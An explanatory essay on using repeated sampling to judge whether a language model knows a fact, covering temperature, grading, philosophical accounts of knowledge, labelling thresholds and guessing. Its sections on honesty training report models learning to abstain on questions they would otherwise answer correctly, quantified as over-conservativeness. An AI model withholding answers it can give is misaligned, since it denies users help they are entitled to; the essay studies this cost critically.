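# When repeated correct answers show that a language model knows a fact

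## What resampling measures and what knowledge is usually taken to require

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Researchers who want to find out which facts such a model knows often ask it the same question several times and conclude that it knows the fact if a large enough share of its answers are correct. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the share of correct answers measures and on what knowledge requires, a question philosophers have never settled.

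*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which well-known band played its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk, to which the answer is Oasis. Suppose a tester asks a model this question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model names Oasis seven times, names another band twice, and once replies that it does not know. Each response is a resample, a fresh answer from the same model to the same prompt, with randomness in the choice of words. The share of correct resamples, here 0.7, is the sampled accuracy. Ten is a realistic number of attempts. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses ten for each question in a trivia test set, and takes the number of correct answers as a measure of the model's performance and confidence.

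### From one prompt to different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely next token. The program picks it, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and now "Darwin" should be the most likely. The probability of a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. If "Charles" and "Darwin" each had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce "Charles Darwin" about 81 times in a hundred.

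Resamples differ because the program usually draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Every draw also changes the text on which later draws depend, and one early difference can send two resamples to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The program divides each logit *u* by the temperature *T* before applying softmax, so that token *i* gets the probability

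p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/T)

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The model is the same in every row and only the temperature changes, yet the probability of "all" falls from near certainty to just over one in four.

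The model, prompt and temperature together determine the probability of a correct response, counting every wording that would be correct. Sampled accuracy estimates that probability, but only roughly with ten resamples. A model with an even chance of naming Oasis would do so seven or more times in about 17 percent of such tests, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for seven correct responses out of ten is roughly 0.40 to 0.89. More resamples narrow the interval, but they still estimate the probability only for this prompt at this temperature.

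The probability that a model gives a particular answer does carry information about whether that answer is true. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked several models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and checked the most frequent answer. For every model, more frequent answers were more often correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly equalled its chance of being correct. This pattern across a large pool of questions gives a reason to trust frequent answers in general, but it doesn't explain why a model repeats any particular answer.

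### What greedy decoding removes

A tester can avoid random draws by always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding, or temperature 0). In the toy example, the program would then print "all" every time, although "all" has a probability of only 0.44 at temperature 1. Repeated greedy outputs therefore don't show whether the top token is slightly or much more probable than the alternatives.

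Some researchers nonetheless treat a single correct greedy answer as proof that a model knows a fact. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses exact match at temperature 0 to select 1,000 questions per dataset and model, and describes them as cases where the model "demonstrably possesses the required knowledge". *Inside-Out* (2025) also starts from questions with a correct greedy answer, but then samples 200 more answers to each at temperature 2 and keeps the questions that produced at least one wrong answer. Enough questions remained to pick 500 for each of four kinds of fact. The paper uses a high temperature to produce errors, so the result does not show how often models err in ordinary use. It does show that a model can give a correct greedy answer and still give wrong answers to the same question when sampled.

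An average score can stay still while some questions go from right to wrong and others go from wrong to right. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions in four models and found that the share of questions with complete recall moved by less than half a percentage point. That stability is reassuring for anyone ranking models, but less so for anyone asking whether a model knows a single fact, such as the one about the Boardwalk.

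Greedy decoding does not remove all variation in practice. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), had a Qwen model respond 1,000 times at temperature 0 to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The variation came from the load on the server. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they add, the results can differ slightly. That difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors has similar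 effects. These are worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

With some recent models, a tester cannot choose greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature setting, so a tester who requests temperature 0 still gets a response, generated at whatever setting the provider uses.

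### How a grader marks the answers

A second language model usually grades the resamples, using the question, a reference answer and the response. Wei and colleagues had their grader choose from three grades. A response is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They also estimated that about 3 percent of their questions had problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources.

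The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) still uses the same three marks. Its "not attempted" mark covers abstentions, which are responses such as "I don't know" that give no answer, and also responses too vague to make a factual claim.

Clear names are easier to grade than numbers and hedged answers. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the original grader ten times on each response and read the responses whose grades varied most. Approximate figures were a recurring problem. In one case, a model said that 8,333 UN Volunteers had served in certain missions in 2019, and the original grader marked it wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. After Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to the reference answer, the same response was marked correct. They also decided that a response listing several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted,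 so that a model cannot score by naming every possibility.

Their grading prompt also has an example of a correct response that names Barack Obama's two daughters, then adds that the speaker is not sure and would have to double-check. This rule is sensible for a test of accuracy, but it means that a resample can count as correct even when the response expresses doubt about its answer.

Calderon and colleagues exclude abstentions when they grade a question. If *c* responses are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade is c/(c + i). The imagined model therefore scores 7/9, or about 0.78, rather than the 0.7 it would score if all ten responses counted. The gap can be much larger. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 19 percent of all questions and 54 percent of those it attempted.

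### What it takes to know that something is so

The kind of knowledge at issue is what philosophers call propositional knowledge, which means knowing that something is the case, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to swim. Most recent discussion starts from an analysis with three conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) describes it, a person knows a proposition if and only if the proposition is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Truth is required because nobody can know what is false. Belief means outright belief, which is close to having settled the question, so merely leaning towards one answer is not enough. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. If someone is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, their belief was true but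 they did not know it.

Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. Smith has good evidence for his conclusion, but it is true because of coins he never counted. Almost every philosopher agrees that he does not know it.

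Many philosophers have since looked for a condition that excludes this sort of luck. Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. Safety requires that the believer could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief in the same way. Sensitivity requires that the believer would not believe the proposition by the same method if it were false. No analysis of knowledge is generally accepted, and some philosophers doubt that one exists.

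People also use "know" in a more relaxed sense, which is the closest one to sampled accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from John Hawthorne. If someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural reply is the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Some philosophers accept this as a lightweight sense of "know" that needs only true belief, while others regard it as loose talk. Most hold that there is also a stronger sense, and that theories of knowledge are about the stronger one.

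In 1966, Colin Radford used the case of an unconfident examinee to challenge the belief condition instead. Albert thinks he has forgotten his English history and is only guessing, but he gives the right year for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. His evidence that Albert knows it was that he also gets most of the other questions right, which suggests that he once learned the material. Critics reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he is too unsure to know. Radford and the tester both infer knowledge from a run of right answers, but Albert answers many different questions, while the tester resamples the Boardwalk question ten times.

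Research on language models has mostly used something close to the lightweight sense. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace much of this research to a test in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". They set out five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and found that most such studies loosely followed those based on true belief, but didn't check whether the belief was consistent with the model's other beliefs, as these definitions require. They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions.

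### Storage, production and knowledge

The sentence "the model knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" can mean that the fact is stored somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. It can also mean that the model can state the fact when asked, or that the model has the same relation to the fact as a person who knows it.

Calderon and colleagues separate the first two meanings by experiment, under the names encoding and recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test what they call knowing, they used four questions without the article: two in the direction in which the article states the fact and two in reverse, each pair in different wordings. With *g(q)* for the grade on question *q*, and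 τ for a threshold that they set at 0.5, the definitions are:

- encoded: g(q) > τ for at least one of the two tasks that supply the article's text
- known: g(q) > τ for all four of the questions that do not

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly, and 11 to 12 percent even when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. Reverse questions were harder for nearly every model. A model that can name the venue where Oasis first played may fail to name the band that played its first show at the Boardwalk, yet still pick Oasis from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise finds that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training.

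So a low score on the Boardwalk question would be poor evidence that the fact is missing. A high score is better evidence that it is present, provided the answer is hard to guess. Even then, "stored" is an imprecise word. The encoding test measures what a model can produce with a great deal of help from the prompt, and *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes. There may be no single place in the network where the fact about Oasis is either present or absent.

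The seven right answers are direct evidence that the model can produce the name Oasis under this prompt and at this temperature, and probably does so more often than not. To count a model as knowing a fact, Calderon and colleagues also require it to succeed in both directions and in more than one wording. Their definition is still about outputs, with no separate requirement that the model believe the answer or have reached it in a way that rules out luck.

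A model could pass all of these tests without settling whether it knows the fact in the philosophical sense. Suppose a music writer confused two clubs and happened to write, correctly, that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and every text in the training data that states this fact copied it from that writer. The model would hold the fact and name Oasis ten times out of ten, but its answer would be true by luck, much as Smith's belief about the coins was.

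## How a sampled accuracy threshold sorts questions into known and unknown

In the Boardwalk example, the model answered "Oasis" in seven of ten resamples, for a sampled accuracy of 0.7. Researchers choose a threshold, written τ, and count a question as known if its sampled accuracy reaches it. There is no standard threshold. Some researchers accept one right answer in 256 and others require ten out of ten, so this question would count as known in one study and unknown in another.

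The procedure is short. A researcher draws *m* answers to a question *x*, grades each one, and divides the number of correct answers, *c*, by *m*. The researcher then compares the result with τ and attaches a label:

- k(x) = 1 (known) if c/m ≥ τ
- k(x) = −1 (unknown) if c/m < τ

Most researchers who apply this rule use the labels to train the model to answer known questions and abstain on unknown ones. A wrong label therefore teaches the model to guess, or to withhold an answer it would usually have got right.

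### The rule in *Alignment for Honesty*

The notation k(x) comes from *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023). They started from Confucius's saying that it is wisdom to say "I know" when you know and "I don't know" when you don't. To apply this to a model, they had to tell which questions it knows the answers to. They thought it impractical to look for the knowledge directly, because developers rarely disclose their training data and a model can fail to use a fact it has learned. So they used the accuracy of the model's answers as an approximation, which they called "far from perfect".

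They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and set τ at 0.1, so one right answer in ten was enough. A model that named Oasis once and nine other bands in the remaining answers would count as knowing who played at the Boardwalk. They chose a low threshold to encourage the model to attempt any question it can sometimes get right.

Their definition of an honest response also uses the label. A response has a value of 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if it is an abstention, and it is honest only if this value multiplied by k(x) equals 1. That happens when the model correctly answers a known question or abstains on an unknown one. A correct answer to a question labelled unknown gives −1, so it isn't honest by this definition.

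For training, Yang and colleagues took 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-Chat models on them. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) They compared four ways of turning the ten resamples into training examples:

- **ABSOLUTE** uses only the label. For a known question, the model learns to give one of its own correct answers, picked at random. For an unknown question, it learns a stock apology for not being able to answer.
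- **CONFIDENCE-NUM** uses the same labels but puts the sampled accuracy in front of each answer to a known question, as in "I'm about 90% confident".
- **CONFIDENCE-VERB** does this in words, from "I'm really not sure about this" up to "I'm absolutely certain".
- **MULTISAMPLE** has no threshold. Every resample becomes a separate training example, and the apology replaces each response that is not correct.

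ABSOLUTE would produce one example with the answer "Oasis" from the Boardwalk resamples, while MULTISAMPLE would produce seven examples with that answer and three with an apology.

The low threshold seems to have visibly affected the training set. Yang and colleagues chose the questions so that the model got half of them wrong with greedy decoding, yet they estimated that around 25 percent were questions the model could hardly be expected to know. If that estimate rests on the same rule, the model must have answered many of the questions it failed at temperature 0 correctly at least once in ten tries at temperature 1.

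### What the honesty scores reward

To see what the training had done, Yang and colleagues put 9,960 other TriviaQA questions to the 13-billion-parameter model before and after it, using greedy decoding both times. They calculated four scores:

- The prudence score covers the questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after training. It is the share of these on which the trained model abstains.
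- The over-conservativeness score covers the questions that the model answered correctly before training. It is the share of these on which the trained model abstains.
- The honesty score is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness).
- Accuracy is the share of all responses that contain the correct answer, even if the response also expresses doubt.

| Model (all figures in percent) | Honesty | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
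|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before honesty training | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Prompt that permits abstention, no training | 60.64 | 33.77 | 12.50 | 64.70 |
| ABSOLUTE | 68.88 | 47.70 | 9.94 | 71.30 |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 74.37 | 61.11 | 12.38 | 69.80 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 74.12 | 58.91 | 10.68 | 73.34 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 75.91 | 67.72 | 15.89 | 68.88 |

The model scored 50.00 before training because it never abstained, so it got nothing for prudence and full marks for avoiding excess caution. The score does not mean that the model was honest half the time, since a model that abstained on every question would also score 50.

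Training on the threshold labels (ABSOLUTE) raised the honesty score to 68.88. The model abstained on almost half of the questions it would not have got right, but it also withheld about a tenth of its correct answers. MULTISAMPLE reached 75.91 but had an over-conservativeness score of 15.89 percent, which means it withheld about 1,170 of the roughly 7,340 answers the model got right before training, compared with about 730 for ABSOLUTE. The model got only about 2,620 questions wrong before training. Because the honesty score averages one percentage from each group, a useful abstention raises it roughly three times as much as a needless one lowers it. Someone who minds both errors equally might prefer CONFIDENCE-VERB, which had nearly the same honesty score as MULTISAMPLE and lost almost no accuracy.

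A second test shows more clearly what is lost when a yes-or-no label leaves out how often the model was right. Yang and colleagues created 1,000 questions asking who wrote a given scientific paper from 2023, chosen so that the model could not know the answers. The ABSOLUTE model abstained on 34.2 percent of them, and the CONFIDENCE-NUM model on 87.3 percent. Both had the same ten resamples per question and the same threshold, but CONFIDENCE-NUM kept the sampled accuracy in its training examples, while ABSOLUTE treated a question answered correctly once in ten tries the same as one answered correctly every time.

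These results are good evidence that labels from resampling can teach a model to abstain on more of the right questions. They are weaker evidence that the labels identify what the model knows, because the scores don't use k(x). The scores compare the trained model with the greedy answers it gave before training, which is a different test from one right answer in ten at temperature 1.

### Stricter thresholds and graded categories

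Yang and colleagues also tried higher values of τ. Prudence and over-conservativeness both rose, as expected when more training examples are apologies. They recommended a higher threshold for users who care most about trusting the answers.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, but labelled a question known only if all ten were correct. By this standard, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat model knew 45.05 percent of the test questions. Yang and colleagues had found that the same model answered 69.07 percent of their TriviaQA questions correctly with greedy decoding. The two teams used different graders and slightly different question sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a ten-out-of-ten rule labels many questions unknown that the model gets right with greedy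 decoding.

Cheng and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice of strategy, since a high one makes the assistant conservative and a low one makes it aggressive. After fine-tuning on the strict labels, the model answered 28.57 percent of the test questions correctly and abstained on another 46.19 percent that were labeled unknown. It wrongly abstained on 19.24 percent, which were labeled known, and gave wrong answers to the remaining 6 percent. The truthful rate, which is the sum of the first two percentages, rose with the threshold. Part of that rise could come from the measure if the researchers relabel the test set for each threshold. A stricter threshold labels more questions unknown, so more of the same abstentions would count as truthful.

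A single threshold forces every question into one of two classes. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used four instead. They worked with PaLM 2-S, a Google model without instruction training, and put four solved examples in front of each question so that the model would answer in the right format. The choice of examples affected the answers, so they used ten different sets. For each set they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, or 170 answers per question in all. The categories depend on which of these were correct:

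| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues counted the first three categories as known. They reasoned that if a model can sometimes produce the right answer, it must have some association with the fact. This is a much weaker claim than saying the model knows the fact, and some right answers may be guesses. In their example of a WeaklyKnown question, about Scott McGrew's occupation, the greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor", and the samples included "Musician" and the correct answer, "Journalist".

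Fine-tuning the model on other questions and then retesting it showed whether the categories predicted later accuracy. When the fine-tuning set had the natural mix of categories and training stopped at its best point, the model correctly answered 98.0 percent of HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6 percent of MaybeKnown, 14.1 percent of WeaklyKnown and 1.8 percent of Unknown. The categories therefore did predict later accuracy, at least in the one model tested. These results are a problem for any lenient two-way rule, because it would put WeaklyKnown questions in the same class as HighlyKnown ones despite the large gap in accuracy.

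More recent papers use different rules. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew 256 answers per question and marked a question as outside the model's knowledge only if none was correct. They used these labels for some of their comparison methods and for one variant of their own. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model's response is correct and describes no repeated sampling at that step. Calderon and colleagues, who require success on several questions about the same fact, drew eight answers to each and set the threshold, τ, at a majority. They reported that their findings were robust to the choice of τ. This supports their overall percentages, but a question with four or five right answers out of eight can still switch between known and unknown when the threshold changes.

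Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They sampled eight answers to each question and labelled it known if at least 75 percent were correct, weak if at least 25 percent were, and unknown otherwise. A question with one correct answer in eight is therefore unknown under their rule, although Yang and colleagues would count it as known.

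Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, dropped the threshold from the training data. They sampled 20 answers per question and trained the model to predict the share that would be correct. A system must still make a yes-or-no choice between answering and looking something up, so they set a threshold afterwards, on a fifth of each test set, where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

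Yang and colleagues would therefore label the seven right answers about the Boardwalk "known", Aijaz and colleagues would label them "weak", and Cheng and colleagues would label them "unknown", although the model is the same in each case.

### How often chance decides the label

Even with a fixed rule, the label depends partly on luck. Let *p* be the model's true success rate on a question, meaning the probability that any one resample is correct at the chosen prompt and temperature. If the resamples are independent, the probability of exactly *j* correct answers out of *m* follows the binomial formula:

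P(j correct) = [m! / (j!(m − j)!)] × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ

Yang and colleagues label a question known if at least one of ten sampled answers is correct. If each answer has probability p of being correct, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a question the model answers correctly only 5 percent of the time is labeled known about 40 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues label a question known only if all ten answers are correct, which has probability p¹⁰. Under their rule, a question the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time is denied the label about 65 percent of the time.

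The same formula gives the chance of a known label under five of the published rules:

| True success rate | Any of 256 (Wei, Yang and colleagues) | 1 of 10 (Yang and colleagues) | 5 of 8 (Calderon and colleagues, one question) | 6 of 8 (Aijaz and colleagues) | 10 of 10 (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 10% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| 5% | >99% | 40% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| 25% | >99% | 94% | 3% | <1% | <1% |
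| 50% | >99% | >99% | 36% | 14% | <1% |
| 75% | >99% | >99% | 89% | 68% | 6% |
| 90% | >99% | >99% | 99% | 96% | 35% |
| 99% | >99% | >99% | >99% | >99% | 90% |

Blind guessing among four options would succeed 25 percent of the time. At that rate, the one-in-ten rule would label a question known 94 percent of the time, because it requires only one correct answer in ten samples.

The harm from these errors depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has a success rate of 5 percent on 500 questions and 90 percent on another 500. The one-in-ten rule would label about 700 of them known, but the model would nearly always get about 200 of those, or 29 percent, wrong. Training on these labels would teach it to answer questions it can hardly ever answer. The ten-out-of-ten rule would label about 826 unknown, though the model would get 39 percent of those right nine times in ten. Training would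 then teach it to apologise when asked questions it usually gets right.

A researcher can also use the answers to put bounds on the success rate. Ten correct answers out of ten support only the claim that the rate is above about 74 percent (a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound), because a question with that rate would still produce ten correct answers 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). One correct answer out of ten supports only a rate above about half a percent. Ten wrong answers out of ten are consistent with a rate as high as 26 percent, so even if one correct answer in ten is enough to label a question known, an unknown label does not show that the model is unable to produce the answer.

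Drawing more answers helps only if the threshold stays a fixed share of them. With τ at 0.1 and 100 resamples, a question needs ten right answers, and one with a 5 percent success rate would pass about 3 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. More resamples make an "at least one right answer" rule more lenient, which is why almost every question passes with 256, but they make an "every answer right" rule stricter. Supporting a success rate above 90 percent would take 29 correct answers out of 29, and a question with a 95 percent success rate would fail that test more than three times in four.

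Aijaz and colleagues measured this kind of error directly by drawing a fresh set of answers from the same model. Of the unknown labels, 98.9 percent stayed the same, but only 59.6 percent of the weak labels did. They also tested how well fewer resamples reproduced the labels from all eight. For questions labelled unknown, a single answer gave the same label at least 98.9 percent of the time. For the others, a single answer agreed 57 to 79 percent of the time, and four answers agreed 88 to 94 percent of the time. The four-answer figures are somewhat inflated because those answers were among the eight that set the label. The overall pattern makes sense because luck matters most to questions near a threshold, and most of the unknown questions in this collection had success rates near zero.

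Keeping the sampled accuracy as a number, as Ni and colleagues did, does not remove the sampling error. With 20 resamples and a true rate of 50 percent, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. But these errors fall on both sides of the true rate and tend to average out over many training questions. Errors from a threshold often don't average out. With τ at 0.1, for example, a question with a 5 percent success rate can only be mislabelled as known.

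### How temperature, grading and abstentions move the label

The true success rate in these calculations depends on the researcher's sampling settings. Suppose a single token decides between the right answer and one rival, and the right answer has a probability of 5 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its probability falls to about 0.3 percent, and the chance of passing the one-in-ten rule falls from 40 percent to about 3 percent. If the right answer instead has a probability of 90 percent at temperature 1, the lower temperature raises it to nearly 99 percent, and the chance of ten correct answers out of ten rises from 35 percent to 88 percent. Lowering the temperature moves the samples towards the greedy answer, which makes the lenient rule harder to pass in the first example and the strict rule easier to pass in the second.

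In the data of Gekhman and colleagues, 17 percent of the questions are WeaklyKnown. Greedy decoding never produced a correct answer to these questions, and they count as known only because of correct answers sampled at temperature 0.5. Using greedy decoding alone would have put 53 percent of the questions in the unknown class instead of 36 percent.

Some researchers also limit which tokens the program can draw. Cheng and colleagues set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach 90 percent. With this setting, the program always draws a token that has a probability of 95 percent. If that token is wrong, the right one can never appear, however many answers the researcher samples.

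The grading method can change the labels just as much. Aijaz and colleagues checked whether each response contained the reference answer, and in a pilot with 200 English questions they found only six that a model knew. After they added alternative names for the same answers, the number rose to 30. They estimated that the grader still misjudged 4.6 to 13.4 percent of responses, depending on the model, mostly by marking right answers wrong. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match and reviewed 100 responses that had failed it. Ninety were wrong, six gave the right answer in other words, and four were either broader or narrower than the reference answer.

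Such errors do not average out over resamples as random ones would. If the reference answer lacks a common spelling of a name, the grader can mark the same correct response wrong ten times out of ten. A faulty reference answer has the same effect. One TriviaQA question asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, and the reference answer is "True". The model Yang and colleagues tested replied that he was not, or that there was no evidence that he was. They pointed out that there is no conclusive evidence either way, but a grader that follows the reference would mark all these replies wrong and label the question unknown.

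The label can also depend on whether abstentions count toward the total. Yang and colleagues included them, unlike Calderon and colleagues. With τ at 0.1 and ten resamples, this doesn't affect the known label, since one right answer is enough under either method. At higher thresholds it can. The Boardwalk model scores 0.7 with abstentions included and 0.78 without them, so it would pass a 75 percent threshold only if they were excluded. A model that abstained nine times and was right once would score 0.1 with abstentions included and 1.0 without them.

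Researchers also have to decide how to grade correct answers that express doubt. Yang and colleagues treated any response with a phrase such as "not familiar with" as an abstention, even if it also contained the right answer, and Aijaz and colleagues never marked a hedged answer correct. Under the grading prompt for SimpleQA Verified, many of the same responses would count as correct.

These choices made little difference in some of the studies. Calderon and colleagues left out fewer than 5 percent of responses and found that handling them differently barely changed the results. Aijaz and colleagues calculated that hedged but correct answers could affect at most 0.21 percent of their unknown labels. But even a single model can abstain at very different rates. Llama-3.1 hedged on 51.5 percent of the questions it did not know in Arabic and on 5 percent of those in English. Training also changes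 the rate. The LLaMA2-Chat model that never abstained on TriviaQA did so on hundreds of questions after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the treatment of abstentions would matter far more when applying the same threshold to the trained model.

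## Correct answers that come from guessing or from the wrong cues

Even when sampling and grading errors haven't distorted a "known" label, the label shows only that the model usually produces the right answer. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) uses an imaginary quiz to illustrate how this differs from knowing the fact. A quizmaster asks for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, and the contestant correctly says French. The quizmaster then asks the same question about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and the contestant says Italian. Jean is a typical French name, so the contestant may have guessed both answers from the names.

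BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, behaved much like this contestant. Poerner and colleagues asked it for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It gave French for Marais, but Italian for Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

A correct answer can be lucky in at least three ways. A model may pick at random among the possible answers and hit the right one (a blind guess). It may have no information about the person but give an answer common for that type of question, such as London for a birthplace (a base-rate guess). Or it may respond to something in the question that happens to point to the right answer, such as a surname that suggests a nationality (a lucky cue).

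The same doubt applies to the Boardwalk question. The club was in Manchester, and Oasis is one of Manchester's best-known bands. A model that linked the club to the city and the city to the band could name Oasis every time without having stored anything about the concert.

### Why more resamples do not expose a lucky cue

Resampling is a good way to detect blind guesses. A model that picks at random among four options gets ten resamples out of ten right about once in a million tests. Base-rate guesses are harder to detect. Suppose 60 percent of the people in a question set are American. If the model says "American" in 60 percent of its resamples, it scores ten out of ten on a given American about 0.6 percent of the time. If it always says "American", it scores ten out of ten on every American.

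A cue can produce the same answer as consistently as knowledge can, because every resample uses the same prompt with the same name in it. Sampling a thousand answers about Jean Marais instead of ten would give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "French", but it would not show why the model gives that answer.

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on choosing each person's nationality from 99 options, given only the name. At temperature 1, the model was right 75.9 percent of the time, and a majority vote over five resamples raised this to just 76.3 percent. If each resample had an independent 75.9 percent chance of being right, the vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time. The model must therefore have repeated most of its mistakes, and cues in a name can produce repeated correct answers in the same way.

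In those tests, nobody could be sure what the model was using to answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) avoided this problem by planting a known cue. Some models trained on questions whose accompanying text contained a shortcut to the correct answer. When the test questions had the same shortcut, these models scored close to 100 percent. They scored 13 percent without it and almost zero when it pointed to a wrong answer. Models trained without the shortcut scored slightly above 60 percent in every condition. A tester who saw only the results with the correct shortcut would have concluded that the shortcut-trained models were much better.

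### Correcting a score for guessing

Examiners have long corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing, and the same arithmetic works for a set of questions put to a model. Let *k* be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and *g* the share of the remaining questions that it gets right by guessing. If the model never abstains and always answers the known questions correctly, then

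observed = k + (1 − k)g

Solving for *k* gives

k = (observed − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose the observed accuracy is 70 percent. If guesses succeed 25 percent of the time, *k*, the share of questions whose answers the model knows, is 0.45/0.75, or 60 percent. Out of 100 questions, it knows the answers to 60, guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 of those right. If guesses succeed 60 percent of the time, *k* is 0.10/0.40, or 25 percent. The model then knows only 25 answers and gets 45 others right by guessing.

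| Success rate of guesses (g) | Known questions out of 100 (k) | Lucky correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | <1 |
| 25% | 60 | 10 |
| 48% | 42 | 28 |
| 60% | 25 | 45 |
| 70% | 0 | 70 |

The result depends heavily on *g*, the chance of guessing correctly, which is hard to measure when the questions contain cues. With 99 nationalities to choose from, a blind guess is right about 1 percent of the time. But Inoshita also trained a simple classifier only on short runs of letters in names, and it was right 48.1 percent of the time. Using that rate as *g* would reduce the known share from 70 to 42 percent.

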